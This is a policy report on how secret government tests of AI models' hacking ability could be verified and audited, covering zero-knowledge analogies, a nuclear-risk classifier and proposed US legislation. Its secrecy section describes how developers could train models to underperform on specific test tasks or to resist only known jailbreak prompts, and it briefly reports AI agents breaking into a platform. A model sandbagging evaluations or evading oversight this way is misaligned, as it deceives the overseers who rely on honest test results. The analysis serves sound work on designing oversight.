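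In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a different solution in which the instrument never records the secret. Their earlier paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in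 the buckets.

With warheads, the marbles are bubbles that neutrons create in a set of detectors. The owner preloads each detector with the "negative" of a neutron image of a real warhead, so that the negative and the image add up to the same number of bubbles everywhere. The inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors goes behind which object, and a neutron source then irradiates the objects. If every detector ends up with the agreed total, the objects match and the inspector has seen only a uniform, uninformative pattern.

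The late random choice exposes cheating. An owner who presents one real warhead and one fake can prepare a matching set of detectors for each, but the inspector has only a 50 percent chance of pairing each set with the item it matches. The chance that the cheating goes undetected falls to about 3 percent over five rounds.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of this using two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a metal hood. The team used seven detectors and ran five scenarios ten times each. When the hidden arrangement matched the reference, the detectors showed only random variation around the expected total of about 1,200 bubbles. The test easily detected a reversed arrangement and an added or missing steel cube. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium gave a weaker signal, which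 chance alone would produce about 1.3 percent of the time. The experiment used no nuclear material and viewed the objects from only one angle.

The team also calculated the odds for a larger inspection. If an owner presents nine fakes beside one real reference warhead, the owner's best strategy is to prepare nine fake sets of detectors and one genuine set. The owner escapes for certain only if the genuine set lands on the reference warhead, a one-in-ten chance. If each mismatch has a 10 percent chance of going unnoticed, the total chance of escape is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. A second independent inspection would cut it to about 4 percent.

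A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops nuclear weapons and ways of monitoring them, reviewed zero-knowledge warhead verification in 2014. Its main objection, reported in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), is that the method proves only that the objects are alike. They could all match each other and also match an empty container, so somebody has to establish by other means that the reference object is a warhead. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) suggests using a weapon chosen at random from a missile base during an unannounced visit, on the reasoning that a country wouldn't deploy fakes. The problem isn't fully solved, and *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) still describes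 the best protocol as "not entirely formulated".

American officials restricted GPT-5.6 for being on a par with Mythos, using Mythos as the standard. Even a perfect test of whether the two models were equally good at hacking would not have shown whether Mythos was dangerous enough to restrict.

The panel thought the inspector's late choice was among the most valuable parts of the scheme. It doesn't depend on neutron detectors, so an auditor of AI systems could use it too. Suppose the NSA records all 400 attempts in a test, ten at each of forty networks, and publishes a commitment to each record. The auditor then picks 30 records at random and asks to see them in full. If 40 of the 400 attempts were faulty, for example because a tool was missing, the auditor would have about a 96 percent chance of opening at least one of them. The NSA would have to show a cleared auditor fewer than a tenth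 of its records, and couldn't know in advance which ones to tidy up. This works only if the auditor can recognise the fault in the record.

A problem in arms control also supports one argument for keeping a cutoff secret. Some inspection systems check whether an object has certain agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Glaser and colleagues point out that once the parties fix those values, a cheating owner knows exactly how much material it can remove without detection. Knowing the NSA's cutoff would help a developer in the same way.

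### A nuclear secret turned into a filter

An agency can turn part of its secret knowledge into a tool that people without clearances can use, instead of proving something about a secret test. The best-documented case began in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the American nuclear stockpile, started testing Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

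After a year of these tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic could receive. Anthropic used it to build a classifier that flags the worrying conversations.

The two sides then had to check the classifier without the NNSA revealing secrets or Anthropic revealing its users' conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate new ones, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

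Anthropic reports that the final version caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. The prompts it missed were 5.2 percent of the harmful ones and 3.8 percent of the total, which implies that about 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful. If there were exactly 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. With no errors in 80 attempts, the true rate of false alarms could still be close to 4 percent.

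That uncertainty matters a lot in real use, where almost every conversation is harmless. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of them, but a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would also flag nearly 10,000 harmless ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some real conversations that were only about the news. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were trying dangerous prompts without knowing it was on. Anthropic doesn't give an error rate for real traffic.

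Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has questioned whether the classifier addresses a real danger. She argues that a model that never had access to nuclear secrets can't reveal them, so filtering its conversations achieves little. The published error rates aren't evidence either way, because they measure agreement with the NNSA's labels, not how much the conversations would help someone build a weapon. The NNSA may have evidence on that from its year of tests, but it hasn't published any.

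The NSA could do something similar with its hacking test. It could build an unclassified set of practice networks, compare results on it with results on the classified test, and publish how often both put a model on the same side of the cutoff. Developers could then check their own models before submitting them, and outside auditors would have a substitute with a known error rate. But a developer that can run the substitute as often as it likes will learn roughly where the cutoff is.

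### When a faithful test is a bad test

The methods differ most in whom an outsider still has to trust and in how far anyone has tested them.

| Method | Whom outsiders must still trust | Scale so far |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The agency, to follow the document it committed to | Practical now, at almost no cost |
| Hashmark | Whoever reports the score | No experiment |
| Sequestered test set | The tester | NIST's testbed, with three image-analysis tasks |
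| Trusted execution environment | The maker of the secure hardware | A compressed model with 8 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | Whoever chose the test | A model with 250,000 parameters |
| Zero-knowledge object comparison | Whoever vouches for the reference object | Metal cubes and seven detectors |
| Shared classifier | The agency that supplied the indicators and checked the labels | More than 300 synthetic prompts, then live use |

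Even a method that required no trust in anyone would show only that a particular test gave a particular result. It could not show whether the test was adequate, since the hash of a badly chosen cutoff looks no different from the hash of a good one. South and colleagues write that a proof of this kind is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

Elicitation is a less obvious gap because it also affects the application question. The model in the earlier example solved about 8 of the 40 networks with one attempt at each and about 36 with ten. An enclave would certify either score. If the NSA included the number of attempts, the tools and the prompts in its commitment, a cleared auditor could later see that it had allowed only one attempt. The auditor would still have to decide whether one was enough, and the surest way to find out is to put more effort into elicitation and see whether the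 score rises. The model may also perform below its ability, and Bricman acknowledges that hashing the answers can't prevent this.

Verification can interfere with good elicitation. All the methods for certifying a score depend on fixing the test in advance, but skilled testers change their prompts and tools when they see how a model fails. An agency that wanted a certificate for every result might end up with a rigid test that understates what models can do. It could instead run the fixed test in an enclave for the record, then let its testers spend the rest of the 30 days trying whatever they thought might work. It would designate the model if either part exceeded the cutoff. The auditor could check the fixed part by comparing hashes, but someone who understands hacking would have to read the logs from the other part.

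## Proposals for disclosure and for auditors with security clearance

A published hash helps an auditor only if the government gives someone the right to see what was hashed. Since June, researchers, policy groups and members of Congress have proposed ways for officials to disclose more about the American review or let outsiders with security clearances check it. Most accept that part of the test has to stay secret. There are good reasons for secrecy, although the White House has given few.

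### The case for secrecy

Suppose the forty practice networks were public, the cutoff was 20, and a developer's model could break into 23 of them. The developer could get under the cutoff by training the model to fail on four particular networks, leaving the rest of its hacking skill alone. The testers would see 19 successes and 21 failures, as they might with a model near the cutoff that hadn't been trained to fail. If the tasks are secret, a developer that wants to cheat has to make the model worse at hacking in general, and so worse at finding flaws for paying customers. If the cutoff is secret too, the developer doesn't know how much worse is enough.

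Developers can also train a model to do better on a test. If officials published the prompts they use to get around a model's refusals, a developer could train the model to refuse those prompts while leaving it vulnerable to others, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they were.

Foreign governments and criminals could also read a published test. Tasks built around flaws in real software would reveal which flaws the NSA knows about. A detailed threat description might point attackers to the targets that officials think they defend worst. Even a list of designated models would help thieves by identifying the models most worth stealing. Secrecy also lets the NSA add a task the week after somebody discovers a new kind of attack, without public consultation.

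These arguments are strongest for keeping the tasks secret and fairly strong for keeping the cutoff secret. They give much less support to hiding the procedures, since nobody can train a model to game a time limit or a right of appeal.

Semafor defends the White House, arguing that "there isn't a ball to hide yet" because the science of testing is immature. It compares AI with aviation in the 1920s and thinks the reviews are mainly meant to let the government learn early what new models can do. Anything about offensive hacking would stay private anyway. If Semafor is right, the public is missing less than critics fear, but the secrecy also protects less. Immature tests are also likely to contain mistakes, which outside experts can't find without seeing the tests. Semafor concedes that nobody uses secret methods to approve drugs or test cars.

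### The case for openness

Twenty-eight organisations wrote to President Trump on 9 September 2026 asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity, as well as consumer groups such as Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

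The letter's signatories accept that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework. They want its "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". Officials could supply nearly all of that without revealing any test tasks, although "standards" might include the cutoff. The letter is therefore compatible with most of the case for secrecy.

The signatories mainly argue that the public should know the rules the government follows, because it gets early access to very powerful models and may be able to restrict them. They add that Congress is writing its own AI laws and needs to see what the administration has already set up. They also warn that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and harm smaller and open-source developers.

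Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that companies that release open models don't know whether they could submit one for review or what would happen if they did. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Nolan gives no figures for lost business, and the exclusion of open models also spares their developers a 30-day wait. But telling these companies whether they may take part would not help an attacker.

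### A public screen in front of a secret test

De Mooy models her proposal on the encryption export rules, which contained public limits on key length while the government's own assessments stayed classified. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. A company could tell from its own design whether a product was over the limit before selling it. De Mooy wants a similar public screen for AI, based on computing power or on described capabilities such as automated cyberattacks. A developer would use it to predict whether officials will review its model, and the classified test would come afterwards.

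Hacking ability is harder to screen for than the bit length of a key, which is part of the key's design, because a model's score depends on how testers elicit its abilities. Officials would have to publish testing instructions along with a capability screen, and developers could then aim to score below it. Training compute is more like bit length, though De Mooy accepts that it predicts ability poorly. She treats the screen as an administrative device and wants officials to watch for later changes to a model, consider how widely the developer releases it, and update the criteria.

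Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July as H.R. 9925. The bill uses public criteria based on compute and money to select the models and developers it covers, although Saxena described its duties as depending on what a system can do. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including fine-tuning and other later training. Counting later training partly addresses De Mooy's concern about changes that stay under a threshold.

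A new Commerce Department official would review the bill's thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for keeping or raising them, but could not lower them. If better algorithms let a company build a dangerous hacking model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. A higher threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication, which is about how long frontier training compute takes to double.

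If officials set the screening threshold too high, dangerous models never take the secret test, so officials have reason to set it well below the level that worries them. The chemical-plant programme that GAO audited similarly used a public list as a first screen, followed by a confidential score.

A screen would help a budget office even if the cutoff behind it stayed secret, because the number of covered releases can't exceed the number that pass the screen. The earlier hypothetical assumed a cost of $22.5 million per covered release. If nine releases a year pass the screen, a compulsory review would cost developers at most $203 million, which is below the statutory amount of $214 million. If fifteen pass, the maximum is about $338 million, which exceeds the statutory amount, so CBO would need more information.

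The government could also publish its criteria for trusted partners. In August, De Mooy estimated that roughly 100 organisations had early access to models and found no published rules for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then write criteria based on the function an organisation performs. An auditor could compare the list of partners with such criteria without seeing the test.

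### Annual statistics

De Mooy also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. She thinks classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. On the earlier invented figures, a 24-day delay costs a developer about $16.4 million in lost sales, plus $2 million for compliance. If a report listed ten reviews and six designations, with an average delay of 24 days for the six, those six would have cost developers about $111 million.

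Few companies build models of this kind, so even the total number of designations can reveal secret information. If officials reported one designation in a year when only two plausible models came out, readers could guess which model it was and start to narrow down the threshold. Officials could publish ranges, or combine two years when the numbers are small. The extra disclosure would often be slight, because a count does not include any model's score and OpenAI has already announced that it submitted Astra.

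Statistics would be almost no help in judging whether the threshold is adequate, because six designations out of ten could result from a reckless cutoff or a far too cautious one.

### Written reasons, deadlines and appeals

Under De Mooy's proposal, every review would end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to collect more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. The developer would receive written reasons, with narrow redactions, and could appeal to a different government authority. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release unless they invoked a legal power to stop it.

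The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, has a similar default. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would make NSA reviews compulsory and give the agency 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer could deploy its model if the government failed to finish in time. On the earlier invented figures, a 60-day delay would raise the cost of a covered release to about $43 million. Five such releases a year would then exceed the statutory amount, compared with ten under a 30-day delay.

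Under a default to release, an overworked agency might let a hazardous model through because it ran out of time. Rosen and O'Brien quote Theo Bearman's view that longer access can support a more rigorous assessment. De Mooy responds that officials who still have concerns at the deadline should have to say what law lets them continue. That would protect the public only if such a law exists and the officials know enough by then to use it.

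It is also hard to give reasons for a decision based on a secret test. If officials tell the developer only that its model exceeded the threshold, the developer has nothing to dispute, but a full explanation would disclose the tasks. An appeal body with clearances could read the whole file, but the developer's lawyers would be arguing about evidence they hadn't seen. The lawyers could still ask how many attempts the testers allowed and whether the safeguards were off, and officials could often answer without describing a task.

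The FRONTIER Act contains a detailed appeal procedure, though for a different kind of decision. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

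At the hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of proof and would have to give the developer all the information the order was based on, with no exception for classified material. If the Secretary had relied on an NSA score, the developer would have a claim to see it, though the administration would almost certainly resist. The bill offers no other obvious way to get access to the classified test. The hearing wouldn't help the developer in the earlier example, because a designation under the executive order doesn't suspend anything.

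The procedure may also be too slow. By De Mooy's count, the June shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted nineteen days, and an order that short could end before the Secretary had to rule on an appeal. Until an order became final, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it.

The bill would make this procedure the only lawful way for the government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented the June order against Anthropic. The Commerce Department could reply that it was controlling exports to foreign nationals, which is a different ground.

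### Inspectors general and a sunset clause

Under De Mooy's proposal, a reviewing agency that failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress and keep a public log of any waivers or extensions. If it kept failing to report, the review would expire or need new approval from Congress.

An inspector general who received such a notice could read the files. But department heads can block some of these inquiries, so notifying Congress is probably safer.

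The sunset clause would have little effect on the present framework. Because the framework is voluntary, officials would lose hardly any legal power and could keep asking companies informally for early access. A sunset would matter more in a law like Gottheimer's, which makes review mandatory for developers. Even then, Congress would be threatening to end a security review because officials missed a paperwork deadline, and members might renew it every time to avoid blame for a lapse.

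### Public reports with classified annexes

GAO published most of its findings on the nuclear threat descriptions and kept the sensitive details in classified versions. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to send Congress each emergency order within three days. The submission would be similarly divided, unclassified as far as practicable and with a classified annex if necessary.

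The private verifiers that the bill creates would also write a public version of their reports. This version could omit trade secrets and security information, or put them in a confidential annex, but it would have to describe what was missing and explain why.

Officials could put everything of interest in the annex. In response to the freedom-of-information suit, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld 60 pages in full. The bill has a partial remedy for the verifiers' reports. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, could challenge a redaction as too broad, and Commerce would have 30 days to review it.

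The bill has no such procedure for the classified annex. The annex would go to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and both judiciary committees. The intelligence committees, whose staff routinely work with NSA secrets, are not on the list.

### Auditors with clearances

Better disclosure would not let outsiders judge whether the NSA's practice networks are any good, because someone has to inspect the networks to do that. In the Federation of American Scientists' October proposal, Mingyan Liu suggests that federally funded research and development centres, which do research for the government under long-term contracts, could do this. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

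The Defense Department would designate these centres as outside assessors of the evaluation standards, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. She argues that the centres have no stake in whether a model is covered, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers' money.

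Liu admits that another assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This answers the objection about money better than the one about time, since a check that took a week would use up nearly a quarter of the 30 days. The centres could avoid the delay by examining a sample of finished reviews instead. Their findings would come too late for the developers concerned, but could still be used to correct the test.

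Independence from the government is harder to secure. Under this proposal the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, would choose the assessors. A centre that embarrassed the NSA might reasonably worry about its next contract. GAO could try to hire a centre itself, but the agreements that keep the centres from taking industry money might also hinder that.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed two other measures. Bearman wants standards for access to models, so that qualified outsiders can run rigorous tests. Their results would provide a second opinion on a model's ability, but would not give anyone access to the NSA's test. His colleague Joe O'Brien wants a reserve corps of experts who already hold clearances for emergencies, because the government hires and clears people too slowly to respond to a crisis. An audit agency could use the same experts, since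 it also needs people who can read an attack log and start work without waiting months for a background check. The NSA would still have to agree that they needed to see this particular secret.

Gottheimer objects that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He may well be right that they lack these now, but neither think tank proposes to replace the government's decision, and a shortage of cleared testers is also a reason to clear more of them.

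Auditors with security clearance would still be unable to publish classified findings. If one concluded that the cutoff was far too high, the public might learn only that the NSA had accepted a recommendation.

### The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would create a new kind of private auditor, the independent verification organisation. The idea was already in the wider draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the benchmarks and methods it meant to use. It would lose its licence if technology made those methods obsolete. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless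 it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as narrow and subject to notice and comment. The public could therefore read and comment on the draft licensing rules, which it can't do with the NSA's test.

The bill provides for two kinds of audit, which check different things:

- **Compliance audit.** A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework, and doesn't need a licence.
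- **Verification.** A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also retain a licensed verifier. The verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and reports at least every six months.

"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It does not set an acceptable probability for such an incident, and the verifier has to weigh the risk against benefits that nobody can measure precisely, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

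Under this bill, neither kind of auditor would see the NSA's threshold. Their access comes only from the developer, and the bill has no provision on clearances or the classified benchmarking process. Despite the broadly worded duty to cooperate, a developer that had received a classified score from the NSA could not lawfully show it to a verifier that lacked a clearance. But the verifier would have to describe any important gap in its access, so readers might learn that a government score existed.

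GAO would have to report every year on the market for verifiers, including how many there are and how independent they are of the AI industry. The report would not have to cover the NSA's test.

Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed this model of verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science changes, whereas a test written into law would become outdated. It describes the verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, however, verifiers can be sued over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so the main penalty they face is losing their licence. Each developer also picks its own verifier and may look for a lenient one. The threat of losing the licence discourages leniency, but perhaps only after a failure has come to light.

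The verifiers could still help indirectly in judging whether the secret threshold is adequate. In its past audits, GAO needed something to compare a secret criterion with, and the verifiers' reports could provide that. If a licensed verifier reported that a model posed a serious cyber risk and the NSA had not designated it, a congressional committee would have good reason to ask why.

### A bill that its sponsors are still rewriting

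At the end of November 2026, the FRONTIER Act was far from becoming law. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September. He also wanted to add language on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In mid-September, Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for an Energy and Commerce Committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

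On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. It would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). In July, Fathom had asked for something like this power to order corrections. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the full text was not yet out, so the revised bill might treat clearances or classified information differently.

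The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers. Ted Lieu, one of their new House leaders, is drafting a rival bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican in the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

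Verification would start slowly even if Congress passed the July version. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to retain a verifier.

### Outside audits in the states and under the White House Accord

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors will check compliance with the state's frontier-AI safeguards. Such state laws rely heavily on safety frameworks that developers write themselves, so an Illinois audit may largely test whether a company has kept its own promises. A state also can't give its auditors access to federal secrets.

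A federal law might end the Illinois audits. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas including third-party auditing. Trahan's November outline would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal law.

California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help a company or regulator find out who an auditor is, but a registered auditor would still need a security clearance and a threshold to audit against.

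Six companies promised to hire external auditors under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, but those auditors can examine only what the companies show them. They could confirm that a developer released the same model it had submitted, but not that the NSA scored it correctly.

| Audit | What the auditor compares the developer with | Access to the NSA's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | The developer's own published framework | None |
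| FRONTIER Act verification | The bill's standard of acceptable catastrophic risk | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state's safeguards, probably through the developer's framework | None |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing; it concerns a registry of auditors | None |
| White House Accord | The company's own commitments and records | None |

### The proposals by audit question

Of these proposals, only giving auditors security clearance could let them address the questions of cost, adequacy and application directly. They would still need evidence from outside the test to judge the cutoff.

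| Proposal | Cost question | Adequacy question | Application question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public screen before a secret test | Yes; it caps the number of covered releases | Only for the screen itself | Shows which models officials should have tested |
| Annual statistics | Yes; they give the number and length of reviews | No | Reveal delays, but not errors in a single case |
| Written reasons and an appeal | Slightly; they document individual delays | No; an appeal takes the threshold as given | Yes, for a developer that appeals |
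| Notice to an inspector general and a sunset clause | Slightly | Only if Congress reopens the question at renewal | Only if the notice leads to an investigation |
| Public report with a classified annex | Yes, if the public part includes spending | In part; some flaws can be described without the cutoff | In part; the public can learn of faulty procedures |
| Auditors with clearances | Yes, including forecasts of designations | Yes, with outside evidence of harm | Yes, with the testing records |
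| FRONTIER Act verifiers | No | Indirectly, as a second opinion on a model's danger | No |
| State audits and the White House Accord | No | No | Only the developer's side of a test |
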